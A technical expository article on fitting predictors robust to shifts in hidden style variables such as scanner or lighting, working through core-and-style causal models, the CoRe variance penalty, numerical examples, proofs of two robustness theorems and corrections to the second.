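# Robustness to shifts in unobserved style variables: what invariance-based estimators can and cannot guarantee

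## Prediction when hidden style variables change

A supervised predictor is a function that guesses a label, such as a diagnosis, from an input, such as a photograph or a tissue scan. Developers fit it to labeled examples, normally by choosing the function with the smallest average error on them. This works well as long as later inputs come from the same source as the training data. It can fail when a feature of the input tracks the label during training and stops tracking it afterwards. Typical examples are lighting, image quality, the make of a scanner and habits of wording. Usually nobody records these features, so developers can't delete them or check how they relate to the label. Statisticians have proposed several ways of fitting predictors that rely less on such features, and some come with theorems that bound the error under a stated set of changes.

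Digital pathology provides a current example. Its foundation models are large networks that learn from unlabelled tissue images and output numerical summaries (embeddings), which other developers reuse for diagnosis. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, examined 20 of these models on a benchmark of 20,400 image tiles showing tumour or normal tissue. A simple nearest-neighbour vote on the embeddings identified the medical centre behind each tile with a balanced accuracy between 0.91 and 1.00, about as well as it identified the diagnosis (0.93 to 0.99). Such traces of staining and scanning are harmless by themselves, but they become a problem when centre and diagnosis are correlated, for example because one hospital contributes mostly malignant cases and another mostly benign ones. A predictor can then score well by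 recognising the hospital. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes an extreme case in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive with specimens from more than 140 institutions. Each site code stands for one institution paired with one cancer type, so anything in the image that reveals the site code also reveals the cancer type.

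### Risk in training and in use

Write X for the input, Y for the label and f for the predictor. A loss function ℓ puts a cost on each guess. With squared loss the cost is (Y − f(X))²; in classification it is often 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A distribution P describes how often each combination of input and label turns up, and the expected loss, or risk, of f under P is

R(f; P) = E[ℓ(Y, f(X))], with (X, Y) drawn from P.

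The training distribution generates the examples used to fit a predictor, and the test distribution generates the cases it is later applied to. The pooled estimator, known in machine learning as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), is the predictor with the lowest average training loss, fitted without using information about which examples show the same object or come from the same source. Given enough data, its risk comes close to the lowest attainable under the training distribution, but it has no guarantee under any other distribution. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025) point out in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* that generalising to a shifted distribution is impossible for any method without some assumption about what that distribution can be.

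*Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) frames the assumption in terms of environments, which are labelled sources of data, each with its own distribution. The observed environments might be ten countries that supplied data, or successive blocks of years in an economic series. They belong to a much larger set that also includes the other countries or future years. The task is to use the few observed environments to predict well even in the environment from the larger set where the predictions do worst.

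A set of test distributions against which someone wants a guarantee is a shift class (Kostin and colleagues call it the robustness set). For a shift class 𝒫, the robust risk of f is

Rrob(f) = sup { R(f; P) : P in 𝒫 },

where "sup", the supremum, is the least upper bound, in most cases simply the largest value. If 𝒫 contains only the training distribution, robust risk is ordinary risk. Adding distributions to 𝒫 can raise the robust risk of a predictor and can never lower it. The criterion is a pessimistic one, because a single bad distribution counts for everything and the likely ones count for nothing. Kostin and colleagues accordingly reserve it for cases where no probability model over future distributions is at hand, and they mention safety-critical uses as its natural home.

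### The core and style model

Deciding which test distributions are plausible requires some account of how the data are generated. A structural causal model provides one as a set of equations, each of which determines one variable from its direct causes and an independent noise term. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, define an intervention as a change, in some environment, to one of these equations or to the distribution of its noise. Which variables depend on which stays the same across environments. Some variables may be latent, meaning they appear in the equations but not in the data set.

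Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components*, worked with a causal model in which the label causes the input. They search for components of the input whose distribution, given the label, is the same in every domain (another word for environment), and let the remaining components vary. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, keep this division and add a variable for the identity of the object. With D for the domain, C for the core features and S for the style features, their equations are:

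- label: Y ← k₁(D, noise)
- identifier: ID ← k₂(Y, noise)
- core features: C ← k₃(Y, ID)
- style features: S ← k₄(Y, ID, ε) + Δ
- input: X ← k₅(C, S)

The arrow means "is produced from". In a medical example, X is an image and Y is a health condition. The identifier ID is the patient, the core features C are the patient's signs of the condition, and style S covers orientation, resolution and technical noise. ε is the ordinary variation in style between images, and Δ is the intervention, such as the effect of a hospital's new scanner. The developer observes X and Y, and ID for some examples, but never D, C, S or Δ.

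The identifier matters because, in the third equation, C depends only on the label and the identity. Two images of the same patient with the same condition therefore have exactly the same core features and can differ only in style. Such images form an invariant pair, though real pairs fit this description to varying degrees. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* uses a public collection in which every combination of 13 staining protocols and seven scanners covers the same 16,278 tissue locations. For a fixed stain, different scanners imaged the same physical slice, so these pairs are about as close to invariant as real pairs get. Different stains required neighbouring slices, which have the same tissue architecture but not exactly the same cells, so those pairs also differ slightly in their core features.

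The two versions of the model also assume different data. Gong and colleagues know the domain of every example and have unlabelled inputs from the domain where the predictor will be used. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen have neither and instead use identifiers, which need to cover only a small fraction of the examples.

Which features count as style depends partly on how we define the task. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen ask whether grey is part of being an elephant or whether a painted elephant is still one, and they allow that the answer may depend on circumstances. The direction of causation may also depend on how the data were collected. If people photograph objects of a known kind, the label comes before the image, but if annotators label existing images, the image comes first and the equations above describe the situation less well.

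Bühlmann explains the classical result that if the environments leave the equation for Y unchanged and act only on other variables, however strongly, then the linear predictor built on the direct causes of Y minimises the worst-case squared error. The underlying observation that causes give stable predictions goes back to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen see two obstacles to using this result for images, which is why the problem needs a special model. The first is that pixels are effects of the label, so the input contains no causes to build on. The second is that protecting against arbitrary changes to every pixel would rule out using the image at all, so the protection should extend only to changes in style.

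### An example with two features

As an illustration, suppose Y has mean 0 and variance 1. The core feature is C = Y + N, where N has mean 0 and variance 1 and is the same in every example of a given object. The style feature is S = Y + ε, where ε has mean 0 and variance 0.25 and takes a new value in each example. Y, N and ε are independent. We predict Y with aC + bS under squared loss.

The prediction error is (1 − a − b)Y − aN − bε, so the risk in training is

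(1 − a − b)² + a² + b²/4.

Setting both derivatives to zero gives a = 1 − a − b and b = 4(1 − a − b), hence a = 1/6 and b = 2/3. This pooled fit has risk 1/6. It puts four times as much weight on style as on the core feature because style is less noisy. The core-only predictor must have b = 0, so its best weight is a = 1/2 and its risk is 1/2, which is three times the risk of the pooled fit as long as nothing changes.

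Suppose that S shifts by a constant δ in use, as it might with a brighter lamp. The pooled predictor's error gains the term −2δ/3, and its risk becomes 1/6 + 4δ²/9, which passes 1/2 when |δ| reaches about 0.87. A more drastic change reverses the link, giving S = −Y + ε. In the structural model, this is Δ = −2Y, an intervention that depends on the label. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen created such a case by reversing the link between image quality and wearing glasses in face photographs. Under this reversal, the pooled predictor's risk is (1 − 1/6 + 2/3)² + 1/36 + 1/9, or about 2.39, compared with 1 for always guessing 0.

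| Style in use | Risk of pooled fit (1/6, 2/3) | Risk of core-only fit (1/2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Moved by δ = 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Moved by δ = 1 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Moved by δ = 2 | 1.94 | 0.50 |
| Link reversed | 2.39 | 0.50 |

If the shift class contains all constant shifts with |δ| ≤ d, the pooled fit has robust risk 1/6 + 4d²/9 and the core-only fit has robust risk 1/2. With no limit on d, every predictor with b ≠ 0 has infinite robust risk, so the core-only fit is best. With a moderate d, a predictor with a small positive b can have lower robust risk than both fits in the table.

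The constant 0.50 in the last column depends on the distribution of Y staying the same. If the variance of Y doubled, the core-only risk would rise to 0.75 without any change in style. The example is also easier than practical problems because the predictor receives C and S as separate numbers. An image mixes them, so a method must first find which directions in the input belong to style.

### Why this is more than covariate shift

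Much of the work on changing distributions assumes covariate shift, in which the distribution of the inputs changes but the distribution of the label given the input does not. The standard remedy reweights the training examples by the ratio of test density to training density, so that inputs more common at test time than in training count for more. Gong and colleagues note that this works if the training domain is richer than the test domain, but they drop the assumption because it doesn't suit systems in which the label causes the input.

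By Bayes' rule, P(Y | X) is proportional to P(X | Y) times P(Y), so an intervention on style that changes P(X | Y) generally changes P(Y | X) as well. In the running example, suppose that all variables are Gaussian and take an input with C = 1 and S = 1. Its expected label is 1/6 + 2/3 = 5/6 under the training distribution, 1/6 after a shift of δ = 1, and −1/2 after the reversal. Given C = 1 alone, the expected label is 1/2 in all three cases. Reweighting can't correct for the change in P(Y | X), because it changes how much each training input counts, not its labels.

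Kostin and colleagues make the same point for a linear model, X = A + η and Y = βᵀX + ξ, in which only the shift A varies between environments. Because the noise terms η and ξ may be correlated, the distribution of Y given X can change even though β stays fixed. The running example with a constant shift is the special case β = 0 and ξ = Y, where the whole association between input and label comes from that correlation. Their model excludes the reversal because it requires A to be independent of η and ξ, and a shift of −2Y depends on ξ. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen allow the reversal because the distribution of style given label and identity can change in their model. A predictor with a sound guarantee under the linear model could therefore still fail badly in the last row of the table.

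### Who fixes the shift class

A guarantee on robust risk is only as useful as the class of shifts it covers, and the main approaches differ in where that class comes from.

| Approach | Who or what fixes the shift class | Extra data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise variation within the same object | Variation among examples of one object sets the directions; the analyst sets the size | Identifiers for some examples |
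| Penalise differences between environments | Observed differences between environments set the directions; the analyst usually sets the size | Environment labels, from two or more environments |
| Guard against a declared set of distributions | The analyst, before training | None for a set defined by distance; group labels for a set defined by groups |
| Trust pooled training | Nobody states one; protection depends on what the training data cover | None, though varied data help |

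Conditional variance regularisation (CoRe), the method Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen pair with their model, belongs in the first row because it penalises predictions or losses that vary among examples with the same label and identifier. The review *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) discusses it alongside invariant risk minimisation, a method from the second row that looks for a predictor that is stable across several environments. The two methods have similar aims, but CoRe needs a record of identifiers and invariant risk minimisation needs a record of environments.

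The methods in the second row require different conditions. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them. Anchor regression requires data on the variables that drive the shifts and a linear model in which shifts are additive. DRIG, a later extension, also handles shifts in variance, but it still relies on a linear structural model and needs an unperturbed reference environment. The paper's own method needs only two environments with finite second moments (averages of squares and products). Its shift class contains every distribution whose second moments stay below the average over the two environments plus γ/2 times a matrix built from the difference between them. Setting γ = 0 gives the pooled fit, and a larger γ protects against larger shifts, but only of the kind already observed. If neither style nor anything else differed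 between the two environments of the running example, the matrix would be zero and the estimator would stay at (1/6, 2/3) for every γ.

Analysts can choose in advance the set of distributions on which a predictor should perform well, such as all distributions within some distance of the training distribution, or all mixtures of known groups. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen object that a standard distance does not specifically measure shifts in style, and that the right distance is unknown beforehand because nobody knows which features will change.

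The case for pooled training is mostly empirical. Kostin and colleagues report that invariance-based methods often do no better than ERM, and a main reason they give is that the training data do not determine the robust risk used to evaluate the predictor. In pathology, *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft tissue tumours under controlled changes of stain and scanner. Several foundation models showed encouraging robustness, particularly when training included a small number of slides with varied stains. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* examines how much of the gap between centres a better representation closes and how much needs an explicit invariance objective. It treats the two as complements, which seems the more defensible reading for now. In the benchmark that Grisi and colleagues used, all 20 models left some tiles at least as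 close to tiles from the same centre with the wrong diagnosis as to tiles from other centres with the right one. The share of these tiles ranged from 9% to 99% across models, so large-scale pretraining had reduced the problem very unevenly.

In the running example, pooled training recovers exactly the core-only fit (1/2, 0) when the link between style and label is reversed in half of the training examples, because S then has no correlation with Y in the pool. If only a tenth of the examples have the reversed link, the pooled fit moves to about (0.33, 0.43). Its risk under a full reversal falls from 2.39 to 1.37, a large improvement but still worse than always guessing 0.

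## Penalising variation within the same object: large shifts

Pooled training stops relying on style only if the training data happen to break the link between style and label. CoRe instead uses repeated examples of the same object. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen prove that, in one class of models, an infinitely strong CoRe penalty gives the best possible protection against arbitrarily large changes in style.

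### The estimator

Let f_θ be a predictor with adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. CoRe picks the θ that minimises

average training loss + λ · V(θ),

where V(θ) measures variation among examples with the same label and identifier, and λ ≥ 0 sets how heavily that variation counts. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen define four versions of V:

- variance of the prediction: E[Var(f_θ(X) | Y, ID)]
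- standard deviation of the prediction: E[√Var(f_θ(X) | Y, ID)]
- variance of the loss: E[Var(ℓ(Y, f_θ(X)) | Y, ID)]
- standard deviation of the loss: E[√Var(ℓ(Y, f_θ(X)) | Y, ID)]

For neural network classifiers, they apply the prediction penalties to the logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability.

To estimate the variance of the prediction from n training examples, sort them into groups G₁, …, G_m, one for each combination of label and identifier that occurs. An example without an identifier forms a group of its own. With f̄ⱼ for the average prediction in group j, the estimate is

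V̂(θ) = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/|Gⱼ|) Σ_{i in Gⱼ} (f_θ(xᵢ) − f̄ⱼ)².

A group with one member contributes zero to the penalty, so without repeated objects CoRe is the same as pooled training. The formula also makes λ hard to compare across data sets. If 20,000 examples include 500 pairs and no larger groups, then m = 19,500 and 19,000 of the terms are zero, which makes the penalty 39 times smaller than the average over the pairs alone.

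The choice between the four versions made little difference in practice. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen compared them on a glasses-detection task, using a small set of photographs of ten people. Test errors ranged from 15.1% to 15.6%, against 18.1% for pooled training, and the differences among the four were not statistically significant. The versions do differ in theory. With logistic loss and a fixed label, the loss either strictly increases or strictly decreases with the score, so equal losses within a group mean equal scores. Squared loss lacks this property. If the label is 0, predictions of 0.3 and −0.3 have the same loss, so penalising the variance of the loss does not penalise the difference between them.

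### Why the penalty conditions on label and identity

The total variance of the predictions splits into two parts:

Var(f(X)) = E[Var(f(X) | Y, ID)] + Var(E[f(X) | Y, ID]).

The first term is variation within objects and the second is variation between them. In the core and style model, label and identity together determine the core features, so all variation within an object comes from style. Variation between objects includes the differences a classifier needs. CoRe penalises only the variation within objects.

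In the running example, the prediction is aC + bS, and only ε, which has variance 0.25, varies between examples of the same object. The prediction variance within objects is therefore b²/4. For the pooled fit (1/6, 2/3), this is 1/9, and the total prediction variance is 5/6. An infinite penalty forces b = 0, so CoRe gives the core-only fit (1/2, 0).

A penalty on the total variance, by contrast, only shrinks all predictions towards zero. Adding μ · Var(aC + bS) to the risk and minimising gives a = 1/(6(1 + μ)) and b = 4/(6(1 + μ)), so the style weight is four times the core weight for every μ, as in the pooled fit. Penalising the variance of the prediction given only the label Y, which is a² + b²/4, doesn't help either. It gives a = 1/(6 + μ) and b = 4/(6 + μ), so the ratio is unchanged. Given the label, style is the less noisy feature here, so this penalty does not move weight away from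 it.

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen tested both alternatives on photographs in which glasses were associated with one gender in training and with the other in the test set. CoRe improved on pooled training in the reversed test set, but neither alternative did. An unconditional variance penalty still protects against a ball of distributions fixed in advance.

Methods that compare environments face a similar difficulty when they condition only on the label. Many of them look for a representation of the input whose distribution, given the label, is the same in every environment. Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2020), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, give an example where such a representation fails. The input has two features, x₁ = c + α and x₂ = α, where c is a stable feature and α is an offset that depends on the environment. The label is 1 exactly when c is at least 0.

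| Environment | α | c when the label is 1 | c when the label is 0 | Accuracy of the rule x₁ ≥ 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 1 | uniform on (1, 3) | uniform on (−2, 0) | 100% |
| Training 2 | 2 | uniform on (0, 2) | uniform on (−3, −1) | 100% |
| Test | 0 | uniform on (0, 2) | uniform on (−2, 0) | 62.5% |

The offset cancels the difference in c, so in both training environments x₁ is uniform on (2, 4) for one class and on (−1, 1) for the other. The feature x₁ therefore meets the requirement exactly, but in the test environment the same rule misses three quarters of the positive cases.

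One pair of inputs known to show the same object is enough to resolve the problem. An object with stable feature c appears as (c + 1, 1) in one training environment and as (c + 2, 2) in the other, a difference of (1, 1). A linear score that is equal on both inputs must give x₁ and x₂ opposite weights, so it is a multiple of x₁ − x₂ = c, which classifies correctly everywhere.

Mahajan and colleagues prove that matching distributions given the label works if the stable feature, given the label, has the same distribution in all environments. Their simulations suggest that even this condition may not help much in practice. The condition held approximately in synthetic data with a simple unstable feature and a more complicated stable one, but three methods of this kind scored only between 56% and 65% in a new environment. Matching examples with the same value of the stable feature reached 78%.

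### The theorem for unlimited shifts

Theorem 1 of Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen concerns logistic regression with two classes, Y = −1 and Y = 1. The input has p entries and there are q style features, usually far fewer than p. The input must have the form

X = k(C) + WS,

where k may be nonlinear and W is a p × q matrix of fixed numbers. Each column of W is the direction in which one style feature moves the input. The predictor computes the score Xᵀθ, and its loss is log(1 + exp(−Y Xᵀθ)). The running example has the same form of input, with X = (C, S), W = (0, 1)ᵀ and θ = (a, b), so Wᵀθ is simply b.

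The theorem makes three assumptions:

- (A1) For every label and identity, the training distribution of style has positive density in some small ball around the origin.
- (A2) W has full rank q, so that no style feature merely duplicates the effect of others on the input.
- (A3) The number of grouped examples, n − m, is at least q with a probability that tends to 1 as n grows. A pair counts as one grouped example, a group of three as two, and so on.

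The shift class contains changes to the distribution of style given label and identity. Its size ξ bounds how far style may move, relative to its usual variation within an object. L∞(θ) is the limit of the worst expected loss over this class as ξ goes to infinity. The proof assumes the same mix of labels and objects as in training, so the guarantee does not cover a hospital that receives sicker patients, even if its scanner appeared in the training data.

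Under these assumptions, the pooled fit has L∞ = ∞ with probability 1. The CoRe fit with λ → ∞ satisfies

L∞(θ_CoRe) → inf L∞(θ) in probability as n → ∞,

where the infimum, the greatest lower bound, runs over all weight vectors θ. No other logistic regression on the same inputs can have a lower worst-case loss in the limit.

### How the proof works

The first step shows that any weight on style leads to infinite loss. If Wᵀθ ≠ 0, some style shift v has γ = θᵀWv ≠ 0. Moving the style of every example by tv changes every score by tγ. If we choose the sign of t so that tγ is positive, each example with label −1 has a loss of log(1 + exp(Xᵀθ + tγ)), which rises roughly in proportion to |t| as |t| grows. The loss on examples with label 1 never falls below 0, so the average loss goes to infinity.

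It remains to show that the pooled fit has some weight on style. Suppose it had none. Then it would also be the best fit among all weight vectors with Wᵀθ = 0, and the derivative of the training loss would have to vanish in every direction, including the columns of W. With rᵢ = yᵢ/(1 + exp(yᵢ xᵢᵀθ)), that condition is Wᵀ Σ rᵢxᵢ = 0. Inserting xᵢ = k(cᵢ) + Wsᵢ turns it into

WᵀW Σ rᵢsᵢ = −Wᵀ Σ rᵢk(cᵢ).

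We supposed that θ ignores style, so the factors rᵢ depend only on labels and core features. If we hold those fixed, the right-hand side is a fixed vector. The left-hand side still varies continuously with the styles, because A2 makes WᵀW invertible and none of the rᵢ is zero. It therefore equals that fixed vector with probability zero, so the supposition fails with probability 1. This step requires continuous style. A feature with only two values, such as glasses on or off, has no density and falls outside A1.

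The second step concerns CoRe. Two examples in the same group have the same core features, so their inputs differ by xᵢ − xⱼ = W(sᵢ − sⱼ). With an infinite λ the penalty must be zero, so θ must give both examples the same score, which means (sᵢ − sⱼ)ᵀWᵀθ = 0. By A1 and A3, the groups contain q linearly independent style differences with probability tending to 1, and then Wᵀθ = 0. Conversely, every θ with Wᵀθ = 0 has zero penalty, so the constraint excludes only those θ with Wᵀθ ≠ 0. In the running example q = 1, and a single pair with different values of S forces b = 0.

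With an infinite penalty, fitting a linear CoRe model therefore amounts to removing all directions in which grouped examples differ and then running ordinary logistic regression on what is left. *GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2025) mentions an older, related method from speaker recognition, nuisance attribute projection, which removes the directions associated with the recording channel.

The third step is standard statistics. For any θ with Wᵀθ = 0, the score is k(C)ᵀθ, which doesn't contain S. The worst-case loss therefore equals the ordinary expected loss, and fitting on the real images gives the same result as fitting on hypothetical images without style variation. As the sample grows, the average training loss converges to the expected loss uniformly over θ, so the fitted vector's loss approaches the lowest achievable in this subspace. Every vector outside the subspace has infinite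 worst-case loss, so this is also the lowest worst-case loss over all vectors.

The proof leaves out the ridge penalty on large weights, which practitioners normally include. Without it, logistic regression has no finite solution if a linear rule separates the training classes perfectly. Such a rule almost always exists when there are more pixels than images. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen note that the proof extends to ridge penalties that vanish fast enough as the sample grows. The theorem is easiest to apply when the number of input features is moderate and the number of examples is much larger.

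### Infinite loss and practical harm

The contrast between an infinite and a finite loss matters less than it sounds, because any nonzero weight on style makes the loss infinite. In the version of the running example where half of the training examples have the reversed link, pooled training finds (1/2, 0) with unlimited data. With 10,000 independent Gaussian examples, sampling error typically leaves a style weight of about 0.0085. This fit has infinite risk under unlimited shifts, just like the fit (1/6, 2/3) from the original data. Yet a constant shift would have to reach about 83 to double the risk of the fit with the small style weight from 0.5 to 1, and the standard deviation of ε is 0.5. Many style variables can't move that far. Pixel intensities, for example, have a minimum and a maximum.

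L∞ is also infinite for CoRe with a finite variance penalty. The penalty has zero derivative where the style weight is zero, so the contradiction in the first step still holds, and the fit keeps some weight on style with probability 1. A standard deviation penalty has a kink at zero, so it can remove style completely at a finite λ (λ ≥ 2 is enough in the running example). Most practical fits have infinite L∞, and comparing them requires a limit on the size of the shift.

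Large shifts also look less harmful when measured by classification error than by logistic loss. A large constant shift pushes all scores to the same side, so the classifier assigns everything to one class and its error approaches the share of the other class. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's two-dimensional example comes close to this. They trained on 20,000 points, 500 of them grouped, then shifted the style of one class in the test set. The pooled classifier got every point of that class wrong, for an overall error of about 51%, while CoRe with λ = 1 made almost no errors. Shifts that depend on the label can do more damage. Bai and colleagues prove that for any fixed linear classifier with weight on an unstable direction, some sequence of test distributions drives the error towards 100%. This is much worse than guessing, but the harm is still finite, and its probability depends on how likely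 such shifts are.

### What the best achievable loss can hide

CoRe converges to the lowest worst-case loss that logistic regression can achieve on the given inputs, but that loss can still be high. The constraint Wᵀθ = 0 discards everything that reaches the input along the columns of W, including core signal. Suppose a device records a single number, C + S. Then W is the number 1, the constraint leaves only θ = 0, and the predictor assigns a probability of 1/2 to every case. Its loss is log 2, about 0.69, however well C alone would have predicted the label. If the device also records S separately, the difference between the two readings is C, and the constraint removes no core information. An image with thousands of pixels and a handful of style features may be closer to the second case, but none of the three assumptions limits how much core signal the constraint removes.

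Zero variation within objects also does not identify the core features. Mahajan and colleagues prove that different sets of stable features can produce the same data, even if the developer records the object and the environment of every example. CoRe removes the directions that varied among grouped examples, and its model assumes that the remaining directions have a stable relationship with the label.

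### When the assumptions fail

Core features have to be exactly equal within a group. In the running example, suppose every new measurement adds a small independent error with variance τ² to C. The variation within objects becomes a²τ² + b²/4, and an infinite penalty forces both weights to zero for any τ > 0. The predictor then always predicts 0, with risk 1. More data make this worse. A single pair with differences d_C and d_S imposes a·d_C + b·d_S = 0. If d_C is small, this keeps b close to zero, which is nearly correct. A second pair will almost certainly have a different ratio of d_C to d_S, and the two conditions together leave only a = b = 0. A finite penalty avoids forcing both weights to zero but still discards some core signal.

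Groups of this imperfect kind are common. Two photographs of a person can differ in many ways besides the style feature, and in Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's experiments CoRe worked better with altered copies of one image than with different images of one person. Guessing which examples show the same object adds further error. Mahajan and colleagues' MatchDG algorithm infers matches from the data when none are recorded, and on two image collections its ten best candidates overlapped with the true matches by just over 50%. That may be good enough for a moderate penalty, but an infinite penalty would force many pairs of different objects to have equal scores.

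A style feature that never varies within a group causes the opposite problem, because the penalty doesn't constrain it. If the clinic photographs each patient in one session under one lamp, ε is the same in all of a patient's images. The penalty is then zero for every choice of a and b, and CoRe returns the pooled fit (1/6, 2/3) even at infinite λ. A1 rules this out by requiring style to vary in all directions for every object.

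A penalty that covers only some style features can leave a predictor more exposed to shifts in the others than no penalty would. We can extend the running example with a second style feature S₂ = Y + ε₂, where ε₂ also has variance 0.25 but stays constant within each object. Pooled training gives C, S and S₂ the weights 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. An infinite CoRe penalty removes S, and refitting raises the weight on S₂ to 2/3.

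| Fit | Weights on C, S, S₂ | Risk as in training | Risk if S₂ moves by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.10, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| CoRe, infinite penalty | 0.17, 0, 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.61 |

Bai and colleagues observed this effect on images of cars in which both the background and a nearby object were linked to the label. Penalising differences between the logits of paired images that differed only in background lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 65.1% when the nearby object was changed.

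The assumption that style has a linear effect matters just as much. Brightness, for instance, normally multiplies pixel values, so that X = S·k(C). Two images of one object under different light then differ by (s − s′)k(C). A zero penalty requires k(C)ᵀθ = 0, so every object with such a pair of images gets a score of zero whatever its label. Taking logarithms of the pixel values fixes this case, because brightness then adds the same amount to each transformed pixel. W becomes a column of ones, and the constraint only requires the weights to sum to zero.

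Other kinds of style have no such simple remedy. In another two-dimensional example from Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, the core feature is a point's distance from the origin and the style feature is its angle. No linear score except zero is constant around a circle, so the method needs a nonlinear classifier. One trained with λ = 1 learned a nearly perfect circular boundary, while pooled training gave a test error of about 58%. The theorem doesn't explain this result, because its counting argument holds only for linear scores. A flexible function can be constant within every training group and still vary with style elsewhere. In the glasses experiment with ten people, the network trained with CoRe had a penalty of 0.01 on the training groups and 0.70 on groups of new people. After pooled training, the penalty on the new people was 18.86.

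## Penalising variation within the same object: bounded shifts

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's second theorem covers shifts of limited size, which are more realistic, and CoRe penalties of finite weight. It relates the weight of the penalty to the size of the shift. The main idea is sound, but two steps of the published argument need repair.

### Measuring the size of a shift

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen measure a style shift against the variation already present in the training data. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the style features among examples with the same label and identifier. The size of a shift Δ is

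D = E[ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ],

averaged over all groups. Often several choices of Δ lead to the same new distribution, and then the smallest value counts. This makes D a squared Wasserstein distance, the lowest average cost of moving probability from one distribution to another. (The published definition omits the square in one place, but the proof uses it.) The shift class consists of all distributions with D ≤ ξ.

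In the running example, Σ is 0.25, so a constant shift δ has size 4δ². A shift of one within-object standard deviation, δ = 0.5, has size 1. The shift that reverses the link, Δ = −2Y, has a mean square of 4 and therefore size 16.

The same physical change can be large or small on this scale, depending on how much style varies within the training groups. If each patient's photographs came from similar sessions and Σ were only 0.01, a shift of 0.5 would have size 25. If style never varies within groups in some direction, any shift in that direction has infinite size, so the class contains no such shifts. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen say they expect no future change in these directions, but this expectation would fail if a hospital replaced its only scanner.

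### The theorem

The theorem has two conditions:

- (B1) If the style of every example moves by the same fixed amount δ, the expected loss is a twice continuously differentiable function of δ with a bounded second derivative.
- (B2) Within every group, the variance of style in any direction is at most ζ.

Theorem 2 then states that

sup { E_F[ℓ] : D ≤ ξ } = E[ℓ] + √ξ · E[√Var(ℓ | Y, ID)] + O(max{ξ, ζ}),

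where the expectations on the right refer to the training distribution, and the last term stands for an error of at most a constant times the larger of ξ and ζ. Without that error, the right-hand side is the CoRe objective with the standard deviation of the loss as its penalty and λ = √ξ. A developer who wants to cover shifts twice as long, and thus four times as large in terms of ξ, would double λ. Unlike the theorem for unlimited shifts, this one requires neither logistic regression nor a linear effect of style on the input.

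Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen caution that the result assumes small shifts and little style variation within groups. Otherwise, higher-order terms may dominate, depending on the shape of the loss and the predictor. The result also applies to population quantities, whereas in a finite sample the average loss and the estimated penalty are both noisy. A guarantee for the fitted predictor therefore requires both to converge uniformly over θ. They consider uniform convergence a reasonable assumption in general, but one that depends on the class of predictors and the variance estimator.

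### The remainder is too large

The preprint and the 2021 journal version both give the error as O(max{ξ, ζ}), which is too coarse to be useful. If style has a variance of at most ζ within a group, the standard deviation of the loss is at most of order √ζ. The penalty term is then at most of order √(ξζ), which never exceeds max{ξ, ζ}. With ξ = ζ = 0.01, the penalty and the permitted error can both be of order 0.01. The statement would remain true with no penalty or with twice the penalty, so it gives no reason to choose λ = √ξ.

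A more careful expansion gives a smaller error, which neither version of the paper states. Fix the label and identity and write L(S) for the loss as a function of style. By B2, ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ is at least |Δ|²/ζ, so every shift in the class satisfies E|Δ|² ≤ ξζ. If the second derivative of L is at most M in every direction, then

E[L(S + Δ)] = E[L(S)] + E[∇L(S)ᵀΔ] + r, with |r| ≤ Mξζ/2.

The last step is to express the gradient term in terms of the standard deviation of the loss. This step is exact if the loss is linear in style. Otherwise it adds an error of order √ξ · ζ, provided that the fourth moments of style within groups are at most a constant times ζ². The total error is of order ζ(√ξ + ξ), which is about 0.001 in the numerical case above, compared with 0.01 for the penalty. The error becomes negligible relative to the penalty whenever ζ and ξζ are both small, unless the gradients are close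 to zero. A shift can therefore span several within-group standard deviations if the loss is almost linear over that distance.

The repair needs a stronger smoothness condition than B1, which concerns only the loss averaged over all examples. That average can be flat where the individual losses are steep. In the running example, a constant shift δ changes the risk by b²δ², which has slope zero at δ = 0, although the loss on almost every individual case has a nonzero slope there. The bound M must therefore hold for each combination of label and identity.

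### Averaging over groups

The other problem is how the theorem combines the groups. The shift class limits only the average of ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ, so a shift may move some groups far and others hardly at all. But the preprint's proof finds the worst shift of a fixed size for each group separately, then averages the results.

Call √(∇LᵀΣ∇L) the sensitivity of a group. It is approximately the standard deviation of the loss within that group. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

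sup E[∇LᵀΔ] = √ξ · √E[∇LᵀΣ∇L],

and the worst Δ is proportional to Σ∇L. The correct factor is therefore the root of the mean squared sensitivity, while the theorem has the mean sensitivity. For two equally likely groups with sensitivities 1 and 3, the mean is 2 and the root mean square is √5, about 2.24. The worst shift spends nine times as much of its budget on the more sensitive group. The gap grows when sensitivity is concentrated in a few groups. If 1% of the groups have all of it, in equal amounts, the root mean square is ten times the mean.

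A general result by Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*, supports the correction. They consider all distributions within a Wasserstein distance r of a reference distribution and calculate how fast the worst expected loss grows as r increases from zero. When the distance is based on squared movements, this rate is the square root of the mean squared gradient. Their setting can rule out movement in chosen directions, so it includes the case in which only style can move and Σ is the same for every group.

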